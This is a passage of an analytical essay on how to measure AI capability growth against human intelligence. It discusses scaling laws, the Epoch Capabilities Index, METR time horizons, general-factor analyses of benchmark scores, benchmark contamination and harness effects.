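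One way to weigh brain against culture is to look at cases where only one is present. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee named Viki in their home like a human child. She learned to say about four words. A chimpanzee surrounded by human culture thus picks up very little of it, so the biological difference is essential. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), gives examples of the opposite case. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had long lived well. They ate a local fern, probably without preparing it safely, and died. They were intelligent but lacked the knowledge that Aboriginal people had passed down. Brain and culture multiply each other's effects, so it makes little sense to assign either a fixed share of the gap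 between humans and apes.

The scale on which people place apes and humans is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky has drawn one on which a village idiot and Einstein are close together, with chimpanzees well below and room for AI far above. Vinding tests this picture with chess, where players have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points lower than another's, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

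1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

A chess beginner is rated around 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. The best human would then be about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

This is good evidence that the human range is wide, but weaker evidence that there is little room above it. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and even a perfect player gains no rating points by drawing with an opponent who makes none. Chess ratings therefore have a ceiling that comes from the game rather than from any limit on minds in general. Success at designing a drug or running a company has no such built-in ceiling.

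Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a simple biological change might have made our ancestors far more capable, but doubted that AI would repeat the pattern. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he pointed out that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. Those abilities barely affected whether a chimpanzee survived, so large and easy improvements could remain unused for millions of years. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors, evolution started selecting for them and progress looked sudden. But AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find easy improvements early and make them one at a time.

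The genetic findings fit the evolutionary half of Christiano's argument, because the language-linked stretches of DNA changed quickly in the human line after a long period of little change. The half about AI depends on whether developers are improving every ability that matters, and they can only select for what they measure or what customers notice. If a valuable ability is missing from their tests, such as learning steadily from months of experience, it could lag for years and then improve quickly once someone works on it. The argument therefore makes a jump less likely but does not rule one out.

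Quintin Pope, also an AI researcher, gave a different reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general. Pope argued that an animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic evolution carries on. When people began passing on what they had learned, each generation could start where the last had stopped, and progress sped up enormously. Developers already train AI systems on the writings of human culture, and they carry much of what one system learns into the next. On this view, AI cannot make a comparable gain by keeping learning that would otherwise be lost.

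Vinding reaches a similar conclusion. He calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences, because a species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and later advances only refine or extend what it has. He adds that people can already describe future minds in terms of physics, computation and economics, whereas a chimpanzee cannot describe human affairs at all. This assumes that human thought is general enough to describe such minds, which other writers dispute.

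A first step by definition happens only once, but that does not limit the number of different first steps. The first animals with nerve cells also took a step that nothing could repeat, and language still came later. To rule out another such step, Vinding would need a reason to think that language and cumulative technology were the last. The wide range of subjects that people have explained is some evidence for that, though people may not notice the subjects they cannot grasp.

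As Bostrom pointed out, new copies of a machine can start with everything their predecessors learned, so machines may also take a step of their own. If AI systems learned continually from their work and pooled the results, they might gain something like a second, faster form of culture. Pope himself allowed that rapid progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or deliberately seek out useful training data. Either would be a reason to expect fast growth in AI, but the evidence would have to come from the systems, not from the history of apes.

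## How fast AI capability has grown

Developers can change a language model in at least four ways that have no close human counterpart. One is to give it more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later, whereas human brains took millions of years to triple in size.

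Developers can also train a model on more text, which they count in tokens (words or pieces of words). *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, lists a 2024 model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 70 years, so the model's training text would take more than 4,000 such lifetimes to read.

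A third way is to let the model do more computation for each answer, by writing out long chains of reasoning or making many attempts in parallel. People can also think for longer, but they cannot run a thousand copies of themselves on one problem. Finally, developers can improve the algorithms, including the model's learning rule. Schooling teaches people to use their brains differently, but it does not change how nerve cells learn.

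*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, collected estimates of how fast these inputs were growing in early 2025:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 4.5 times |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times |
| Gains from improvements made after the main training | 3 times |
| Computation available for running models | 2.5 times |
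| Efficiency of running a model of a given quality | 10 times |

Training computation reflects both model size and the amount of data, because it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The figure for improvements after training is the least certain because it is an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. These rates measure spending and efficiency, and a model trained with ten times the computation is not ten times as capable.

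### What more computation buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for what a model gains from size and data. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over a large body of text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data.

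Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Doubling the number of parameters divides the second term by 2^0.34, or about 1.27:

L = 1.69 + 0.0660 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.919

Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by less than 1 percent. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 14.4 percent to 14.7 percent. A second doubling would help less, and no increase in size would reduce the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data, which is why developers increase model size and training data together. Researchers who later reanalyzed the experiment got noticeably different constants, so these numbers are better as an illustration than as a forecast.

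Loss is an average over every kind of text, so it does not translate directly into abilities. Suppose mathematical proofs make up one token in a thousand. If a model became far better at proofs and its loss on them fell by a full unit, its overall loss would fall by only 0.001. Another model could achieve the same reduction by learning the names of more villages. Developers also train models further after this stage, which can make them much better at solving problems without making them better at predicting ordinary text.

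*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction error to human reaction time. Both are easy to measure precisely and correlate with ability, but equal improvements in either need not reflect equal improvements in intelligence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure problem-solving more directly, but each is useful only for a short time. Early models get almost nothing right on a hard benchmark, and a few years later the leading models get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

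They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If s is 1, a model one unit higher scores 73 percent, two units higher 88 percent and three units higher 95 percent. A rise from 88 to 95 percent therefore reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 73 percent.

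A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Capability here corresponds to latent ability in intelligence testing.

A single index cannot describe every model well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Krakauer found that a single factor explains a falling share of the variance, which suggests that such an index may become less accurate over time.

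The equation fixes neither a zero nor a unit, so the researchers had to choose them. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI gives these scores for models that were the best available when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
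| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that data, but its lead over several other models was well within the margin of error. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra.

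Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope was 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterward. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the turning point could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. A more recent Epoch AI analysis divides the models by type instead. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gained 14 points a year, while earlier kinds gained 6.

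An apparent change of slope can also be a false positive. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, and it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold speedup, just short of their twofold threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted several kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the four measures had accelerated: METR's time horizon, the ECI, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Scores on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, had risen at a steady rate. Models get only five attempts at these tasks and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a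 change in pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated mostly involve mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct answers millions of times. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, such as writing a persuasive legal brief or managing a team.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the growth came from computation and how much from better algorithms. Within families of models built to the same recipe, capability rose by about 0.168 units on their original scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. A 4.5-fold increase in computation would then add

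0.168 × ln 4.5 ≈ 0.25 units a year

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the researchers attributed about 0.30 of that to algorithms. If this is right, a developer with a fixed amount of computation would still have made more than half the progress. But the figure of 0.168 is based on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and algorithms could plausibly have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

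### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by how long tasks take people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's research, METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

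For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore cannot reliably do an hour of human work. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

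Epoch AI lists these results from METR's original set of tasks:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

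From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used METR's revised 2026 measurements to estimate that the horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computation they spent on training that rewards correct answers, and that share cannot keep rising.

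Long horizons are difficult to measure because the 90 or 95 percent confidence interval widens sharply once a model can do most of the available tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published interval ran from less than two hours to more than twenty. METR's 2026 revision added longer tasks, but newer models soon approached the limit of those too. METR reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If results leveled off at that point, it would therefore be hard to tell whether progress had slowed or the tasks were no longer difficult enough.

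The result also depends heavily on the conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks, without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier made a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra came close to the ceiling of these tasks too, so even this estimate is rough.

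The ECI and the time horizon show much the same trend on different scales, though the index has risen in a nearly straight line and the horizon has grown exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points on the index went with about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Because the shape of the curve depends on the scale, neither graph alone can settle whether progress is steady or runaway.

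### Why index points are not IQ points

AI's gain of 14 ECI points a year can't be meaningfully compared with the Flynn effect's 0.28 IQ points a year, because the size of an ECI point depends on the scores Epoch AI chose for its two reference models. It chose 130 and 150, which makes the ratio between the two rates 50. If it had chosen 100 and 200, the same progress would be 70 points a year and the ratio would be 250.

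IQ points also have a conventional scale, but that scale is defined by the spread of scores among people of the same age. There is no equivalent population of AI models. Epoch AI's data include a small model from 2023 that scored 54, and leaving out such models would change the standard deviation. GPT-5's score of 150 on the index does not place it anywhere in the human distribution.

Equal steps on the IQ scale or the ECI also don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Test publishers make IQ scores fit a bell curve, and the ECI uses a logistic curve to set its spacing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that other curves could fit the benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. Measured capability would still rise, but the exact shape of the rise might change.

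A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do. If the kind of benchmark in use changes when a new type of model arrives, the index might show a change in pace even if the underlying pace stayed the same. The essay suggests that this could affect the ECI and METR's tasks at the same time, in which case their agreement on a 2024 speedup would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

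Only the time horizon uses a human unit, because an hour of skilled work means the same thing whoever does it. But hours measure how long work takes, not how much ability it requires; copying a thousand addresses takes longer than spotting the flaw in a short proof. The essay notes that if hours measured ability directly, the step from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for its successor would be a larger advance than everything AI had achieved before it, though few people who have used both models would agree that it was.

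Comparisons of rank are safer, because stretching the scale does not change them. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from July 2024, scored about the same on the ECI as GPT-4, the best model in the world 16 months earlier. At the Flynn effect's average rate, a score that once put someone in the top 2 or 3 percent would take about 107 years to become average. Machines have moved past their own earlier best much faster than people have. This comparison does not measure the size of either improvement, and it cannot show a change in kind.

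People and machines can also be compared on the same task in the same units, such as error rates in reading X-rays, ratings in chess or the time needed to fix a piece of software. Each result holds only for that task, so generalizing requires evidence from many different tasks.

### Is the human range a narrow band?

Some writers have instead tried to predict the pace of AI from the human brain. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts set out one such argument and then rejected it. According to this argument, the brains of the least and most able people are almost identical in design, so the human range must be a small part of all possible intelligence, and AI that reaches the bottom of the range should pass the top very soon afterward. Yudkowsky's scale, which puts a village idiot and Einstein close together, fits this argument.

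Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objected that people may differ in how well their brains carry out a design, not in how good the design is. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. An engineer could repair one in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone whose first car is just as slow may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car.

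She applied the same point to genes. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, how much people differ depends on how quickly those mutations arise and how quickly natural selection removes them. People would then differ by about as much whether a better mind was easy or almost impossible to design. The many small genetic effects behind polygenic scores fit this explanation better than a few major differences in design would, but geneticists have not shown that most of those variants are harmful.

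A commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that the leading AI system is already the best its designers can make, so it would be odd for it to contain an easily repaired fault. Developers can improve a design by building it larger, which partly answers the commenter's question. In 2023, Meta released two versions of its LLaMA model on the same day, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, and Epoch AI scores them at 96 and 110. The 14-point gap equals about a year of recent progress at the frontier, but the higher score required more than nine times as many parameters and far more computation, rather than an easy repair.

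Grace's objection defeats the argument that AI will progress quickly because human brains are similar, but it does not show that progress will be slow. Only the record of AI's progress on particular tasks can settle that. AI Impacts later compiled several such records, which show that the time AI takes to cross the range of human ability varies by skill. Go programs went from novice to champion level in about three decades, while chess programs took more than four. In recognizing everyday objects in photographs, AI went from roughly the level of an untrained person to that of a trained person within a few years, by about 2015.

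METR's results provide a rough test for software. If a trainee can handle tasks that take a skilled programmer 15 minutes, and an experienced programmer can handle tasks that take eight hours, the difference is a factor of 32, or five doublings. That would take almost three years at the old rate and a year and a half at the recent one. The leading models covered about that distance between June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes, and February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR changed its tasks between those dates, and the tasks are tidier than most programming jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Still, for this type of work the band between trainee and experienced programmer looks fairly narrow, even though the similarity of human brains was a poor reason to expect that.

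## What rises when AI scores rise

AI models have improved at programming, mathematics and science questions in the same few years. One growing ability might explain all these gains, or developers might have trained many separate skills at the same time. Psychologists faced a similar question about the Flynn effect, and several researchers besides Krakauer have applied psychologists' methods to language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which proposes one such method, calls the analogy between models and human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The statistics work on any table of scores, whether the scores come from people or models.

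### When the test-takers are models

The meaning of a general factor depends on who took the tests. Psychologists usually compare people of the same age, but most studies of AI pool models from different years, and later models are better at nearly everything. Suppose three models released a year apart score 20, 50 and 80 percent in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 percent in history. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even if developers used unrelated methods to improve performance in each subject. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate for the same reason if a researcher tested schoolchildren of all ages together.

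Models are also not independent of one another. Krakauer points out that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and try to do well on the main benchmarks. If a company works on both its mathematics and programming scores before each release, the two will rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so released models are not a random sample.

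Pooling models from several years also makes the factor partly reflect the gain over those years, whereas a factor computed within one generation of people does not capture a gain that everyone shares.

In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in models' scores on five benchmarks. Raw gains ranged from 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge to 34 on competition mathematics. In standard deviations, the fastest benchmark gained only about 1.2 times as much as the slowest. American children, by contrast, gained about eight times as much on Similarities as on vocabulary. The machine gains therefore look more like a rise in one general ability than the Flynn gains do, but dividing by the standard deviation evens out the rates almost automatically, because a benchmark on which scores rose quickly also has a large standard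 deviation when models from all years are pooled.

### A strong general factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analyzed models' scores on 12 tests, taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The tests included arithmetic word problems, school history, medical knowledge and choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. Many of the initial 3,862 models were slight variants of one another, so the researchers removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly, gave similar results.

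The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of people. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

Part of that difference comes from the tests. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that does not come from chance, and low reliability weakens correlations. The standard correction is

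corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

The median reliability of the machine tests was 0.97, partly because many had hundreds of questions and a computer does not get tired. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. If it is 0.78, correcting for unreliability raises a typical human correlation from 0.48 to about 0.62, but raises the machine average only from 0.73 to 0.75. Reliability therefore explains about half the gap between the human and machine correlations. The narrow range of machine tests, none of which measured spatial ability, may explain some of the rest.

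Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four groups familiar from human psychology: fluid reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. A model with these four groups did not produce a usable solution. They had classed the test of plausible continuations as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and only 0.45 with a mathematical reasoning test from its own group. The model that fit had a general factor and one smaller factor combining knowledge and reading. They chose it after examining the data, so it needs confirmation on new scores.

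They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure that it was intelligence. It might instead be achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, just as a student may do well in every subject by studying them all. They left the question open, though Krakauer cites them as favoring achievement. Finding a general factor doesn't settle the question, because either broad training or broad reasoning ability would make scores on different tests rise and fall together.

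### Model size and construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns explains that valid tests of mathematics should correlate with each other, and less strongly with a test of history. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, a high score in mathematics is poor evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a measure of model size. He analyzed scores from 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, which ranged from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance, and model size accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in scores on that factor. Kearns then fitted a different statistical model that included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and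 test score. It produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. He concluded that the single factor had been a proxy for size.

His own comparisons weaken that conclusion. When he kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from each set of puzzles lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the usual figure for people. On average, his model predicted scores on unseen puzzles better than a rival method did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

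The three factors may not be separate abilities either. One involved simple tasks such as counting, another logic and sarcasm, and the third tracking objects through a series of swaps. Scores on the third began to rise only in the largest models. A single ability could produce much the same pattern if the tasks differed in difficulty. Small models would differ mainly on the easy tasks and large models mainly on the hard ones, so scores on easy and hard tasks would correlate weakly and seem to reflect different abilities.

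An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), also found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Kearns describes them as factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. But 29 models are very few for estimating three factors from 27 tasks, and the study's statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

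### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers are now making models that specialize, the general factor should explain less of the variation among recent models than among earlier ones. Krakauer looked for this by dividing models into four periods and analyzing their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
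|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 percent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 percent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 percent |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 percent |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension, which separates long searches for an answer from broad recall.

Four models are too few to establish this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60 percent of the variance on average, because so few points tend to lie close to a line. A share of 64 percent is therefore no evidence for one ability or for two. Krakauer says he could not test the last period statistically, and he found no significant second factor in any set of models large enough to test.

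The better evidence for a decline comes from the two middle periods. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Each period was short, so general progress over time should have had little effect on these figures. For all 19 models with complete scores, Krakauer found that removing the trend over time lowered the share from 90 percent to 77 percent. All ten correlations remained positive, so the general factor does not come only from later models being better.

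The fall from 92 to 77 percent could still have a simpler cause than specialization. Many scores were approaching 100 percent by 2024, which leaves less room for able models to differ. Suppose differences in ability spread the scores on two benchmarks by a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds independent variation of 2 points to each. If the same ability lies behind both, their correlation is

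10² ÷ (10² + 2²) ≈ 0.96

If a ceiling reduces the spread from ability to 2 points, the correlation falls to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The benchmarks would then seem to measure increasingly different things, even though a single ability still determined the scores.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores, and seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative. He took this to mean that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But removing a general factor that weights the tests nearly equally is much like subtracting each model's average score. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

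There is better evidence that some skills are correlated. After Krakauer removed the time trend, competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming. The weakest correlation, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, was 0.47. Clusters of related skills are compatible with a strong general factor, as they are in people.

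The shift that Krakauer reported in the makeup of the general factor was also small. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rotated the factor's weights by 6.4 degrees, which left them almost unchanged. Removing only that model from the full data rotated them by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model could account for most of the shift.

More recent studies still find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 percent for a recent set of leading models, and a comparison with random data supported keeping only one factor. Changing the scoring scale raised that share, whereas an S-shaped curve had split the dominant factor in Kearns's data into three. These figures and Krakauer's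 come from different benchmarks, so comparing them cannot show a trend, but the newer results make it hard to argue that the general factor has disappeared.

### What a general factor misses

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the leading classification of human mental abilities and made each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them later.

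Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. A study of existing models could therefore find that one factor explains almost all the differences between them, even if they all lacked the same ability.

The total also doesn't show which abilities improved. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning on unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7 points, while memory storage stayed at 0. The total depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57.

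In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the search for a hidden ability and defining a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks. They give the example of a robot built for handball, badminton and polo, which can become good at all three without any single "athletic intelligence". They also recommend looking at how success falls as tasks get harder, since two models with the same average may fail at quite different points. With this definition, we can say that AI has become more general without deciding whether one ability or many skills improved. But someone still has to choose and weight the tasks, and those choices can change the result as much as they do in Hendrycks's scheme.

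Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more directly, using three tests that psychologists developed for people. On Raven-style pattern puzzles, people had averaged about 81 percent with pictures, but a small group averaged about 44 percent when the same kind of puzzle used written symbols. Models did better on the symbols. In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box without reason. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of past moves. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description with no new information.

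People had trouble remembering the state of the game, while models had trouble using information they already had. Eight of the ten models did poorly on different versions than people did, and sometimes the order of difficulty was reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a more human pattern. The finding is only suggestive, because just 11 people took the box test and the picture scores may reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. It is still a reason not to interpret a model's score as one would a person's.

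### Familiar questions and faulty tests

Gains on benchmarks can be hollow too, with no matching rise in ability. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's problems and has also memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. Its expected score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

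The extra 8 points would disappear on new questions. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or rewording it, greatly changed models' scores. Such changes should hardly affect a model that had worked out the method.

SWE-bench Verified, once a leading programming benchmark, contains 500 real problems from public software projects, with automated tests to check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions.

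That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly could therefore fail all 82 and score only 84 percent. The two faults also interact, because a test that accepts only one version of a correct solution favors a model that has memorized the original programmer's version over one that works out its own. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect exposure to the answers more than skill. The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure should not be applied to the rest of the benchmark.

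Contamination could also inflate the general factor. If some developers train on more internet text, their models will have seen more of the answers to every benchmark and will score higher on all of them. Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. They generated new puzzles for part of their test, yet the ten models' average scores on the test correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. Scores on the test's picture puzzles, however, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Both figures are imprecise because the sample of models is so small.

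### One model, two scores

A score can also change a great deal while the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time.

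Both results are for GPT-6 Astra, so the gap of 37 points cannot come from a more capable model, though a reader who saw only the two numbers might mistake it for several months of progress. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models. The best score was about 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026, so the rise to 62.7 percent is still very fast progress, although developers also had six months to prepare for this type of game.

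Managing context helps a model keep useful information available, but the model still has to infer the rules and choose its moves, so the gap does not mean that the second harness solved the games. Nor does the gap make 62.7 percent the model's "true" ability and the rest an artifact, since a person may also do worse at a long game without notes. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down.

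To separate the two contributions, researchers could also run an older model in both harnesses. If it too improved greatly, the better harness would account for much of the gain. If it hardly improved, the newer model must have an ability that the better harness lets it use. The answer may differ from task to task. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave models automatic notes, this made no significant difference in the box test but seemed to help in a card-sorting test where the player has to detect changes in a hidden rule.

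The higher score may be the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use the system, but finding out whether the model itself has become more intelligent requires keeping the harness the same.

### Whether the structure has changed

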